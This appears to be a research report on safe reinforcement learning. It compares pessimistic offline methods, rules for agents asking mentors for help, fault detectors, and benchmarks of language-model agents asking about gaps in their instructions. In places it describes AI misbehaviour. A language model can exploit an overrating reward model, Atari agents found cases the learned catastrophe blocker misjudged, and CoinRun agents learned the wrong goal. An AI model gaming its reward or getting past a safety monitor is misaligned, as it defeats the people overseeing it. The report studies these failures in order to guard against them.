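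An agent also needs a way to resume its task. According to Phan, Grosu and colleagues in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), the backup controller in the traditional Simplex design stays in charge permanently once it takes over. Their version retrains the main controller and can return control to it. The F-16 system hands control back as soon as the aircraft is clear of the ground. Liaw and Plaut's agent, however, abstains on all inputs outside its trusted region throughout the run, even if its main policy would have handled every one of them well.

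## Experiments on pessimism with fixed datasets

The theorems on pessimism mostly do not cover deep neural networks. Engineers who train networks on recorded data use cruder forms of pessimism that have no guarantee, so they need experiments to test them. An average score is not enough, because a method can do well on average and still produce a terrible policy in one run out of a hundred.

### Pessimism in neural networks

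The network usually estimates a *Q-value* for each state and action, which is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action in that state and then follows its policy. The estimates for actions missing from the records are guesses. The agent picks the action with the highest guess, and that guess then raises the estimates for earlier states.

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, lowers these guesses directly. During training it minimises the usual prediction error plus

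α × [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action) ]

averaged over the recorded states. The sum runs over all actions, and α sets the degree of pessimism. Suppose the network gives three actions Q-values of 1, 1 and 4, and the records contain only the first action. The extra term pushes the third estimate down about 20 times as hard as the second, and pushes the first one up. If the recorded action already has by far the highest value, the term is close to zero and changes little.

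MOPO and MOReL, also from 2020, learn several models of the environment from the records and then train the agent in simulation. MOPO subtracts a penalty proportional to the models' estimated error from each simulated reward. MOReL ends the simulated run with a large penalty as soon as the models' predictions differ by more than a set amount.

Other methods keep the agent close to the data. BCQ considers only actions similar to the recorded ones, and TD3+BC adds a term to the training objective that favours copying them. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never uses the network to estimate the value of an action outside the records, so it doesn't need to correct unreliable estimates for such actions.

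Developers of language models can use pessimism to guard against errors in a *reward model*, a network that predicts how people would rate an answer. A language model trained to earn high predicted ratings may learn to produce strange answers that the reward model overrates. One precaution is to train several reward models and use the lowest prediction. Suppose three reward models rate a strange answer 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, and an ordinary answer 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The lowest ratings are 0.2 and 0.5, so the ordinary answer scores higher, whereas the strange one would have scored higher under the first model alone. This does not help if all the models share the error, for example because the human raters favoured long answers.

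### Where the 2020 methods stand now

Researchers often compare offline methods on D4RL, a collection of simulated robot tasks with recorded data. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. *RAD* (2026), which proposes a newer method, reports these averages:

| Tasks | Copying | CQL | MOPO | MOReL | DiffuserLite | DL-RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running | 51.9 | 77.6 | 42.1 | 72.9 | 86.0 | 87.5 |
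| Four-legged robot in a maze | 0.0 | 43.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.6 | 83.3 |
| Kitchen chores | 44.8 | 51.2 | 12.0 | 17.8 | 74.0 | 72.1 |
| Moving point in a maze | 13.0 | 7.7 | 1.1 | 53.0 | 34.2 | 66.9 |

DiffuserLite and DL-RAD generate possible future paths with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. DL-RAD is one version of the paper's method. CQL did better than copying on three of the four groups. MOPO did worse than copying on three groups, and MOPO and copying both scored 0 with the four-legged robot.

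Researchers introducing a new method have little reason to tune competing methods well. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) used nearly a million GPU hours to tune ten methods on 114 datasets. The ten included CQL, BCQ and IQL but not MOPO or MOReL. The strongest methods were often close overall, but different ones did best in different environments. Plain copying, which often ranks near the bottom in published comparisons, was much more competitive after tuning.

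### SPIBB and its rivals in their worst runs

SPIBB copies the baseline policy wherever records are scarce. Laroche and colleagues tested it on a grid of 25 squares, where the agent must get from one corner to the opposite one and each move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time. The baseline had an expected return of 0.4, and the best possible policy had 0.6. For each dataset size, they ran the experiment 100,000 times with fresh data and reported the mean result and the mean of the worst 1% of runs.

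A greedy learner improved on the baseline on average, but its worst runs were catastrophic, sometimes even with very large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in thousands of recorded runs, so a lucky outcome could mislead the learner. The worst 1% of runs for the variant Π≤b-SPIBB stayed above the baseline. The original Π_b-SPIBB, which has a safety proof unlike the variant, did slightly worse.

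Two other pessimistic methods had different problems. One subtracts κ/√n from the reward for an action with n records. With the best value of κ, it matched SPIBB on average, but with small datasets its worst runs did worse than the baseline. The other chooses the policy with the best worst case over all plausible environments. It learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where it had plenty of records, and never went to the goal.

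Laroche and colleagues then generated random MDPs with baselines of varying quality. When the baseline was poor, the greedy learner performed better on average and was safer than SPIBB, which copied too much of the bad policy when data were limited. With a baseline 90% of the way from random to optimal, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs. "Safe" here allows a small loss, as in the theorem.

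In the neural-network test, a simulated helicopter has to leave a square region as close as possible to one corner. The reward is between −1 and 10, and flying too fast ends the run with −1. Simão and colleagues repeated this test with 1,000 datasets for each method. In the table, "1% level" is the score that the worst 1% of trained policies fell below.

| Method | Mean, 10,000 records | 1% level, 10,000 records | Mean, 3,000 records | 1% level, 3,000 records |
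|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.27 | 2.18 | 2.27 | 2.18 |
| Ordinary network | 0.25 | −1.00 | −0.77 | −1.00 |
| Reward penalty, κ/√n | 3.16 | 0.23 | 0.37 | −0.99 |
| SPIBB | 3.34 | 2.39 | 2.85 | 1.90 |
| Soft SPIBB | 3.54 | 2.82 | 2.99 | 2.31 |
| Soft SPIBB, estimated baseline | 3.30 | 2.47 | 2.48 | 1.71 |

With 10,000 records, the reward penalty and SPIBB have similar means, but their 1% levels are 0.23 and 2.39 respectively. Comparing only the means would miss most of the difference in safety. With 3,000 records, even SPIBB's 1% level is below the baseline's, and estimating the baseline from the data lowers SPIBB's level further.

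Because the helicopter almost never returns to exactly the same state, Laroche and colleagues counted nearby states as partial matches. Measuring closeness by straight-line distance works when four numbers describe the helicopter's position and speed, but it works much less well for camera images. The counting is also slow, taking about 20 minutes for 10,000 records. The time grows with the square of the number of records, so a million would take about 139 days on the same machine.

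### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Some of the success of pessimistic methods has little to do with the reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents, many of them on wrong rewards. These were zero everywhere, random numbers, or the true reward with its sign reversed. In the "hopper" task, a one-legged robot must move forward as fast as possible without falling over. Agents trained on the wrong rewards with ATAC, a provably pessimistic method, often did much better than the policy that had collected the data. They also kept the robot upright for longer, and in some cases outscored agents trained on the true reward.

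The way the recordings end explains this. A hopper recording stops when the robot falls, so long recordings mostly show good hopping. For the tests with wrong rewards, the researchers also removed the final step, in which the robot falls. A pessimistic learner therefore has no data on what comes after the remaining steps and assumes the worst.

Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so the worst possible value is −100. With the sign of the reward reversed, hopping earns −0.8 per step, or −80 if it continues forever. A pessimistic agent values falling after ten steps at about −98, with −7.7 from the hopping and −90.4 from the unknown that follows. It therefore keeps hopping, whereas an agent that valued the time after a fall at zero would fall over as soon as it could.

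Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a "survival instinct". They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximises whatever reward it is given, subject to staying within the recorded states and actions in the long run. Copying lacks this property because it imitates each action without considering where it leads. In a small grid containing a key and lava, pessimistic value iteration reached the key under all three wrong rewards, while copying failed.

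The effect disappeared when staying within the data was not enough to do well. In a task with a running robot that cannot fail early, every recording lasted 1,000 steps, and agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than copying. On datasets that mixed many policies, agents with wrong rewards also did worse than agents with the true reward, because there were both good and bad ways to stay within the data. CQL was more sensitive to wrong rewards than IQL, although only CQL is explicitly pessimistic.

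The good behaviour therefore came partly from the choice of what to record and when to stop. Careful data selection can make up for a poor reward, which can be useful where a good one is hard to specify. The theorems give a reason to prefer data with wide coverage, but they assume that the recorded rewards are correct. With a poor reward, more varied data can make the agent worse.

Li and colleagues warn that the bias can also work against the user, and then even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour. For example, a hospital's records might end when patients recover and go home. If nobody marked why the records ended, a very pessimistic learner could treat recovery as an unknown outcome and prefer treatments that keep patients in hospital.

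They suggest measuring this bias by training agents on the three wrong rewards and calculating

best score / (best score − lowest score under a wrong reward)

If the best possible score is 100 and the lowest of the three is 80, the estimate is 5. A high estimate means an agent can do well on the dataset without learning anything from the reward. The estimate was infinite for the expert datasets of hopper and a two-legged walking robot.

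### Starting in unfamiliar states

Pessimism steers an agent away from unfamiliar states but gives it less guidance once it is in one. *RAD* tested this by training agents on records from a partly trained robot and then starting them in states that a random policy had reached.

| Robot | CQL | MOPO | DiffuserLite | DL-RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 37.9 | 62.3 | 37.6 | 39.2 |
| One-legged hopping | 63.6 | 39.5 | 60.4 | 90.2 |
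| Two-legged walking | 50.6 | 78.6 | 73.9 | 85.8 |

On two of the three robots, MOPO scored higher in these tests than in the paper's ordinary ones (78.6 against 39.0 for walking). Something besides the starting states probably differed too, so the scores do not measure how much starting in an unfamiliar state lowered each method's score.

In a harsher test with the four-legged robot in a maze, the researchers deleted every recording that entered one corner and then started the robot there. CQL and DiffuserLite both scored 0, although CQL had scored 65.8 in the ordinary version of the medium-sized maze. Restoring 20% of the recordings from that corner did not help either method. MOPO also scored 0, but it had never solved the ordinary version either.

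DL-RAD scored 36.7 with no recordings from the corner and 52.2 with 20% of them. It searches a database of successful runs for states similar to its own, chooses a promising state a little further along one of those runs, and plans a path to it. This is close to the default of returning to a known safe state, and both work only if a route back exists. In the large maze, DL-RAD also scored 0 with no recordings from the corner.

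An agent may also meet a new version of a familiar task. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, found that how well it generalises depends more on the pattern of pessimism than on the amount. For example, if two actions are worth 0.8 and 0.6, subtracting 10 from both doesn't change which ranks higher, but subtracting 0.3 from only the first does.

Researchers trained networks to control a two-jointed arm mounted at four positions around a circle, then tested them at other positions. When the training values were equally pessimistic at all four positions, the arm performed almost optimally, even with pessimism ten times as large as the highest possible return. When the pessimism was uneven, performance fell as it increased. Real datasets tend to produce uneven pessimism because some situations appear in them more often than others. For both CQL and IQL, the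 best remedy was to train the final policy to act consistently across rotated copies of the same situation. This requires the designer to know that rotation makes no difference, which is obvious for this arm but not for most tasks.

### Choosing the degree of pessimism

In the 25-square grid, the reward penalty worked well only in a narrow range of κ. At 0.002 or below it had almost no effect, at 0.003 it worked well, and at 0.004 or above it made the agent too cautious to approach the goal. The theory behind the method recommends a κ of about 100, which would also have kept the agent from approaching the goal.

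The helicopter tests show that a poor choice of settings can easily be mistaken for a poor method. Laroche and colleagues tried values of κ up to 0.1 and reported that the reward penalty's results stayed far below the baseline. Simão and colleagues used κ = 1 with 10,000 records, and the penalty's mean result was well above the baseline. SPIBB's softer version is less sensitive to its settings. In random MDPs, Nadjahi and colleagues found that its results changed smoothly with its error budget, and that any budget from 0.5 to 2 was reasonable.

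Tuning can also change which method appears better. When Omi and colleagues compared BCQ and IQL on 49 datasets, BCQ performed better with settings based on the original papers, but IQL performed better after they tuned both. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used default settings and found that CQL and IQL performed about equally well, while TD3+BC generally performed worse, but suggested that tuning TD3+BC for each environment might improve it.

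Researchers usually tune an offline method by running its policies in the simulator. A hospital cannot do this with patients, so the resulting scores overstate what the method could achieve there. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a fairer test. It gives every method the same limited number of live trials for choosing among its trained policies, and measures how performance depends on that number.

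Without live trials, the engineer has to choose a policy using only the records. Jiang and Xie contrast this with image classification, where engineers can estimate a classifier's error rate by counting its mistakes on unseen images. A new policy takes different actions from those in the records, so evaluating it requires either far more data or further assumptions. Fitted Q evaluation, a common method, estimates the policy's Q-values from the records. Omi and colleagues cite a study of 2,560 policies in which this method often ranked the policies well.

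CQL's results can be hard to interpret. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026), fitted Q evaluation estimated the long-term value of CQL's policy to be 23% above the existing policy's on average, compared with about 10% for BCQ and TD3+BC. But CQL's average immediate reward was 114% worse than the existing policy's, and it ranged from 17% better to 226% worse across five training runs. BCQ's immediate reward barely changed. CQL may have been giving up immediate reward for more later, or the estimate of its long-term value may have been wrong. A manager would need to know which before using the policy.

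### What benchmark scores reveal about safety

Most D4RL scores are averages of only a few training runs, and the main results in *RAD* come from three per dataset. If a method produced a disastrous policy once in 100 runs, there is a 97% chance that three runs would not include one, and it would take about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Laroche and colleagues could measure the worst 1% because their small environments allowed 100,000 runs.

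A score also combines success and harm in one number. The four-legged robot scores 0 if it fails to reach the goal, whether it stands still or runs into a wall. For a warehouse robot, standing still might be an acceptable fallback and running into a wall a serious accident.

Li and colleagues tested whether pessimism could make an agent safe without any special safety method. They used SafetyGymnasium, one of the benchmarks that record harm separately, deleted every recorded step that caused harm, and trained ordinary pessimistic learners on the rest. In preliminary results, these agents performed about as well as the best specialised method for each task and caused little harm, except in tasks that involved moving in a circle. Without the benchmark's labels, the researchers could not have deleted the harmful steps, and a pessimistic learner would have treated those steps as familiar behaviour.

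## Experiments on asking for help in games and robotics

A mentor can provide what a fixed dataset lacks, but only if the agent notices in time that it needs help. The theorems on asking for help assume that the agent can measure exactly how familiar each state is. Experimenters have to replace that assumption with a rule a real agent can compute, then test whether the agent asks at the right moments.

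### Early designs

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders et al., 2017), a person watched an agent learn to play Atari games and blocked any action that would cause a catastrophe. After about four hours, a network trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking. This scheme prevented all catastrophes when they were simple to recognise, but when they were more complex, the agent found situations that the blocker misjudged, and some catastrophes got through. Saunders and colleagues estimated that harder environments would require an infeasible amount of human labour.

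Kenton and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a small number of levels and tested them on new ones. In a simple grid, averaging several networks and adding a blocker greatly reduced catastrophes. Similar methods made no significant difference in CoinRun, a more varied video game. But the networks' uncertainty helped predict whether a catastrophe would happen within the next few steps, so an agent could use it to decide when to call a person.

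### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Both designs leave open how uncertain an agent should be before it asks for help. KnowNo (Ren et al., *Robots That Ask for Help*, 2023) uses data to set this threshold. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the worktop has a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model lists possible next steps and gives each a probability. The robot discards any option whose probability is below the threshold. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

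The threshold comes from a statistical method called *conformal prediction*:

1. Collect N practice situations in which people have marked the correct option.
2. Record the probability that the model gave to the correct option in each one.
3. Sort these N probabilities from lowest to highest.
4. Choose an acceptable error rate, ε, and use the k-th lowest probability as the threshold, where k is ε(N + 1) rounded down.

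With 99 practice situations and an error rate of 10%, k is 10. Suppose the tenth-lowest probability is 0.25. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.50, the metal bowl 0.35 and everything else 0.15, two options reach 0.25 and the robot asks for help. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.80, only that option reaches 0.25 and the robot acts.

This works because a new situation from the same source as the 99 old ones is equally likely to have any rank when all 100 are ordered by the probability of the correct option. The robot discards the correct option only if the new situation is among the lowest ten, which has a 10% chance. This holds even if the language model's probabilities are inaccurate. A model with poor probabilities gets a lower threshold, so more options pass and the robot asks for help more often.

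If each step of a ten-step task has a separate 90% guarantee, the chance of getting every step right could be only 35%. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks, using the lowest probability that the model gives to a correct option at any step.

The guarantee applies to the average error rate across situations. If 5% of instructions involve something dangerous, the robot could get all of them wrong and still meet a 10% error limit. The guarantee also requires the practice situations to resemble those the robot will meet, so it doesn't cover a kitchen robot that was calibrated on clear worktops and then encounters a vase for the first time.

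### An agent that learned to run right

CoinRun is a standard test of what happens when that resemblance fails. A character starts at the left of a level and has to jump over gaps and dodge enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then moved the coin to random places.

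According to Plaut, an agent gets the coin about 95% of the time by the end of training. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent often jumps over it and continues to the wall. It still clears the gaps and avoids the enemies, so it has kept its skills but uses them for the wrong goal. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training. As with the coffee robot and the vase, the training data fit both goals equally well.

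Agents became less likely to ignore the coin as the researchers placed it at random in a larger share of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over just the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. Varying the training works only if the designer knows what to vary, as with adding vases to the coffee robot's training.

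### Rules for asking in CoinRun

Plaut describes two studies of whether a mentor could put the agent right, one by Trinh and colleagues in 2024 and a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues in 2026. The mentor was another trained agent, which knew how to collect coins in random places. In the follow-up, the agent could ask at any step, and the mentor then played the rest of the level. Czempin and colleagues compared several rules:

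- **Asking at the start.** Before each level, the agent asks with probability p, whatever the level looks like.
- **Asking at random moments.** At every step, the agent asks with a small probability q.
- **Highest action probability.** The agent asks when even its most likely action has a probability below some threshold.
- **Ensemble.** The agent asks according to the uncertainty of several trained networks.
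- **Novelty detection.** A method called Deep SVDD fits the tightest possible sphere around the network's representations of ordinary training observations. The agent asks when a new observation falls too far from the centre. The researchers applied one version to the game image and another to the agent's internal state.

Changing p, q or the threshold changes how often the agent asks, so each rule produces a curve of average return against the amount of help used. Asking at the start of a level gives a straight line between the agent's own return and the mentor's. For instance, if the agent averaged 8.3 alone and the mentor 9.5, asking in half of the levels would give 8.9. A more elaborate rule is useful only if its curve lies above this line, because otherwise the agent could do as well by deciding at random before each level whether to ask.

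The two best rules were asking at random moments and deciding when to ask by the highest action probability. The ensemble and the novelty detectors did not beat asking at the start. Plaut calls the success of all the methods "moderate" at best. The plotted returns range from about 8.2 to 9.6 out of 10, so the agent must have collected the coin in most levels even without help, presumably because the coin was often on the way to the wall. That leaves limited room for any rule to improve the score.

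### Why the detectors missed the moved coin

Trinh and colleagues found that help improved performance, but that rules based on the agent's internal state triggered requests only after the agent had made a mistake. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. This is plausible because the coin was always beside the wall in training, so the agent could earn the full reward by heading for the wall without needing to keep track of the coin.

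If the agent's internal state does not represent the coin, moving the coin does not change that state, so a detector that monitors the state cannot detect the move. The first unusual event may come after the agent has passed the coin, when it reaches the wall and the level does not end, which seldom or never happened in training.

This cannot fully explain why the detector that used the whole image also failed, since the image includes the coin. Plaut suggests that the change is too subtle. Researchers usually test novelty detectors on larger differences than a small yellow object in a new position, and CoinRun's levels already vary widely in ways that do not matter. The detector cannot identify this particular difference as one that changes what the agent should do.

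Ensembles have a related weakness, because networks trained on the same levels may all learn to run right and so agree as the agent passes the coin. Kenton and colleagues had more success with an ensemble in the same game because they used it to predict dangers, such as a badly judged jump. Networks trained on few levels may well disagree about how a jump will end.

### Why random moments worked

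If an agent asks for help with a fixed probability q at each step, the chance that it has asked rises with the length of the level, unlike when it asks at the start. With q at 1%, an agent that finds the coin in 20 steps has an 18% chance of asking before it gets there, while an agent still playing after 200 steps has an 87% chance of having asked. Most of the help therefore goes to levels where the agent is stuck, even though the decision to ask uses no information from the game.

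Plaut points out that this works only because going to the wall is harmless. The agent can stand there until it happens to ask for help, and the mentor can then go back for the coin. If touching the wall killed the character, most of these requests would come too late. Plaut proposes making that change to the game in a future experiment.

The same objection applies to any rule that waits for signs of failure. A delivery robot can reasonably conclude that it needs help after circling a building for ten minutes, but a surgical robot cannot wait until an operation is going badly. The theorems on irreparable errors require the agent to ask before it acts in an unfamiliar state, and the best rule in CoinRun does not ensure this.

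### Twenty-three methods in nineteen environments

Results from a single game might not generalize. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called YRC-Bench, short for "yield and request control", and used it to compare 23 methods in 19 environments: three grid mazes, eleven video games and five tasks in which a simulated robot arm follows written instructions. The test tasks differed from the training tasks, for example in the size of a maze or the colours of blocks. CoinRun was one of the games, but its test levels were harder instead of having the coin moved.

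Each environment has a *novice*, which has mastered the training tasks, and a simulated expert, which is good at the test tasks. In the mazes and video games, the expert is a network trained on the test tasks. For the robot arm it is a hand-written program. At every step, a rule decides which of them acts, so the novice can take control back as well as give it up. Each step by the expert costs

α × (the expert's average reward per step)

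where α is between 0 and 1. If the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, its average is 0.2, so at α = 0.5 each step of help costs 0.1. Leaving the whole task to the expert would then earn 10 − 5 = 5 points. At α = 1 it would earn nothing on average. Danesh and colleagues ran each method at six values of α and combined the results into one score.

The designer has to choose the rule before the novice encounters the expert or the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues therefore trained a deliberately weak novice and tested candidate rules on the training tasks, with the real novice acting as the expert. Collectively, methods tuned this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments. However, the researchers had excluded environments where they could not match the weak novice's performance closely enough to the real novice's, so this approach may work less well in general.

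The most successful methods each had the highest score in only three environments, and asking for help at random with a tuned probability beat more sophisticated methods in several. Rules based on the novice's action scores, such as its highest action probability, significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments. The results from CoinRun therefore extended beyond that game.

Danesh and colleagues estimated the best possible performance by using reinforcement learning to train a network to decide whether the agent or the expert should act, giving it access to the real expert and the test tasks. Other methods often fell far short of this "oracle", especially in the video games and robot tasks. Generating rules the oracle's way greatly improved performance in ten environments. Choosing among the existing rules with perfect knowledge of their test performance made little difference in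 most environments, although CoinRun was an exception.

Danesh and colleagues conclude that existing methods consider too narrow a range of rules. A single threshold on a confidence score cannot express a policy such as "let the expert open the door, then take over in the corridor". But the oracle had both a more flexible rule and practice on the test itself, and the comparison does not separate their effects. An agent that has never seen the test tasks may be unable to close part of the gap.

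The oracle experiments are also relevant to the missing coin. In 15 of the 19 environments, the oracle did better when its inputs included the raw observations than when it had only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. A network trained only to act alone apparently retains little of the information needed to decide when to ask for help.

### Detecting faults in a simulated lander

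YRC-Bench scores the whole process of asking, so a poor score could come from bad detection or from bad use of the expert. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested detection alone. Their agent lands a small spacecraft in a simulator, and each flight lasts up to 500 steps. At step 166 they introduced one of nine faults, such as noisy sensors or an engine that ignores commands. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights and tested them on 20 flights with each fault.

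A detector gives every step a score, which should be higher when something is wrong. The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen step after the fault scores higher than a randomly chosen step from the same stretch of a normal flight. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The detector with the best average, 0.874, makes several predictions of the next state from the current state and action, then measures how far the closest one is from the actual next state. A detector based on statistics from the last few steps averaged 0.839, and one based on disagreement among an ensemble averaged 0.720.

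The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for six of the faults. "False alarms" is the share of normal steps that would trigger an alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95% of the faulty steps. "Delay" is the average number of steps before the detector's own alarm went off, and 334 means it never did.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
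| Noisy sensors | Recent statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Engine stuck on one command | Rarity of the state | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| All movements enlarged | Next-state prediction | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Movements gradually enlarged | Next-state prediction | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Sensor readings delayed | Next-state prediction | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Movements enlarged only when the main engine fires | Next-state prediction | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

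Corrupted sensor readings are easy to detect because they look wrong, but delayed readings are hard to detect because each one is an ordinary state that arrives late. Small changes are also hard to detect. When the fault made every movement 15% larger, next-state prediction had an AUROC of only 0.61, compared with 0.93 when movements were 120% larger. A small physical change often does little harm, but a change that looks slight can still make the agent's goal wrong, as when the coin is moved in CoinRun.

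A detector with a good AUROC can still raise its alarm too late. Mittag and colleagues set the alarm threshold for the next-state prediction detector at its highest score on held-out normal flight data, so false alarms were rare but the alarm usually came very late. For the enlarged movements, the detector based on recent statistics had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.899, but its alarm came after 27 steps instead of 297. An agent that needs help before it crashes would be better off with the faster detector.

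The benchmark also exposed a flaw in the common practice of testing detectors by comparing their scores before and after the fault within one flight. One detector achieved an average AUROC of 0.901 by this method. When the researchers labelled the later part of normal flights as faulty, its AUROC was still 0.812, because its scores tend to rise as a flight goes on. When its scores on faulty flights were instead compared with those at the same moments in normal flights, its average AUROC fell to 0.539, barely better than guessing.

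These figures come from one simulated craft with one trained policy, and Mittag and colleagues present them as a demonstration of the benchmark. In five of the nine tests, including those with noisy and delayed sensors, they altered the recording after the flight, so the agent never reacted to the fault. The agent also had no mentor, so the tests did not measure whether an alarm would have led to a safer landing.

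### Taking over for good or handing control back

The experiments differ in how long the mentor has control after the agent asks for help. In the first CoinRun study, the mentor chose a single action and the agent then resumed control. In the follow-up, the mentor kept control until the end of the level. In YRC-Bench, the asking rule determines at each step whether the agent or the mentor acts.

Plaut prefers a permanent handover for high-stakes uses, where the mentor should take over whenever there is substantial uncertainty. It also suits cases where the agent has learned the wrong goal. Suppose the CoinRun agent has run past the coin and asks for help. If the mentor moves one step left and hands back control, the agent runs right again, so the mentor must keep control long enough to reach the coin. One step of help may be enough when the agent has the right goal but does not know how to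 get past one obstacle.

Returning control saves the mentor's time, but the agent must then recognise when the difficulty is over, which may be as hard as recognising that it has begun. Repeated handovers also burden people, who, unlike a simulated expert, cannot take over instantly. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that they apply a fixed penalty for each step of help and that the real burden would vary with the circumstances.

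False alarms take up much more of the mentor's time if the mentor stays in control after each one. In the lander test with enlarged movements, a threshold that catches 95% of faulty steps also flags 17% of normal ones, or about 57 out of 334. If the mentor took over for one step at a time, false alarms would take up only those 57 steps. If the false alarms were evenly spread, a mentor who stayed after the first one would take over within about six steps and fly almost the entire normal flight. A designer who wants permanent handovers therefore needs a threshold that flags fewer normal steps, and will have to accept later alarms or more missed faults.

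The agent did not learn from the mentor between levels in either CoinRun study, so it would need as much help in its thousandth level as in its first. The agent in the no-regret theorem needs less help over time because it reuses the mentor's answers. Plaut suggests testing whether a CoinRun agent could similarly learn from the mentor's demonstrations. It would have to learn that the coin matters, which its earlier training did not require its network to represent.

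## Experiments on language-model agents that ask or stop

A language-model agent uses tools, for example to run code or send email, and works on a task over many steps. This report covers such agents because each step affects the next and because developers can use reinforcement learning to train them to ask for help. The agents face two kinds of uncertainty that are easy to confuse. Their instructions may be incomplete, as when someone requests a quarterly report without specifying calendar or fiscal quarters. Or an action may be dangerous even though the instructions are complete, as when a command to delete old files would destroy the only copy of a database. Most of the experiments test whether agents notice gaps in their instructions.

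### Coding and database tasks with planted gaps

For *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 tasks that strong models could usually solve and inserted three to five gaps in each. Half the tasks involve changing code in a large project, and half involve writing a database query. About 42% of the gaps are missing facts, such as the time limit in a question that asks about "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Another 36% are ambiguities, such as which countries count as the Middle East. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request about schools in northern California that names schools in southern California.

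The agent has a tool called ask_human. Another language model plays the human and compares each question with a list of the gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the missing information. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Each question can fill only one gap. Unlike the mentor in CoinRun, who took over the game, the simulated human only supplies information, and the agent still has to do the task itself.

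Reviewers rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or guessing. For example, they would reject a missing number of retries because an experienced programmer would guess three. Many gaps become apparent only once the agent has started work. Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the databases, but only 11% when it had just the text of the tasks.

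### Scoring questions with Ask-F1

An agent could find most gaps by asking about everything, so the benchmark also penalises irrelevant questions:

precision = relevant questions / all questions

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions and resolves four of them. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. The ordinary average of recall and precision would be 44%. If the agent resolved the same four gaps with five questions, its Ask-F1 would be 80%.

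The score does not account for how serious a wrong guess would be, so a missing detail about date format counts as much as one about which records to delete.

### How far performance fell

The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then with some of it missing and the ask_human tool available. The last three columns describe the questions each model asked.

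| Model | Full information | With gaps | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Coding tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
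| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The falls are steep partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If it had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would resolve all four at least once 36% of the time. That is close to what Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on the database tasks.

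The simulated human also makes mistakes, and in a validation test it recognised 91% of relevant questions. At that rate, an agent that asked one perfect question about each of four gaps would get all four answers only about 69% of the time, unless it rephrased the questions that failed. These mistakes can explain only a small part of the falls. More importantly, the researchers chose gaps that agents could not fill by guessing. In everyday work, an agent can often guess correctly, so the results do not show how often it would fail there.

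Later models did better on the coding tasks with gaps. GPT-5.5 solved 32% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 15%, compared with 9.4% for the best model in the table. On the database tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 27% and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 39%.

### Failing to notice and failing to ask

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to sort more than 3,600 failed attempts by cause. The GPT models failed mostly by acting on false assumptions without detecting that they lacked information. In one database task, GPT-5.4 wrote a query that used a column named "economic_resilience", even though the documentation stated that no such column existed. Access to a human did little to prevent such failures, because the model did not detect that it needed help.

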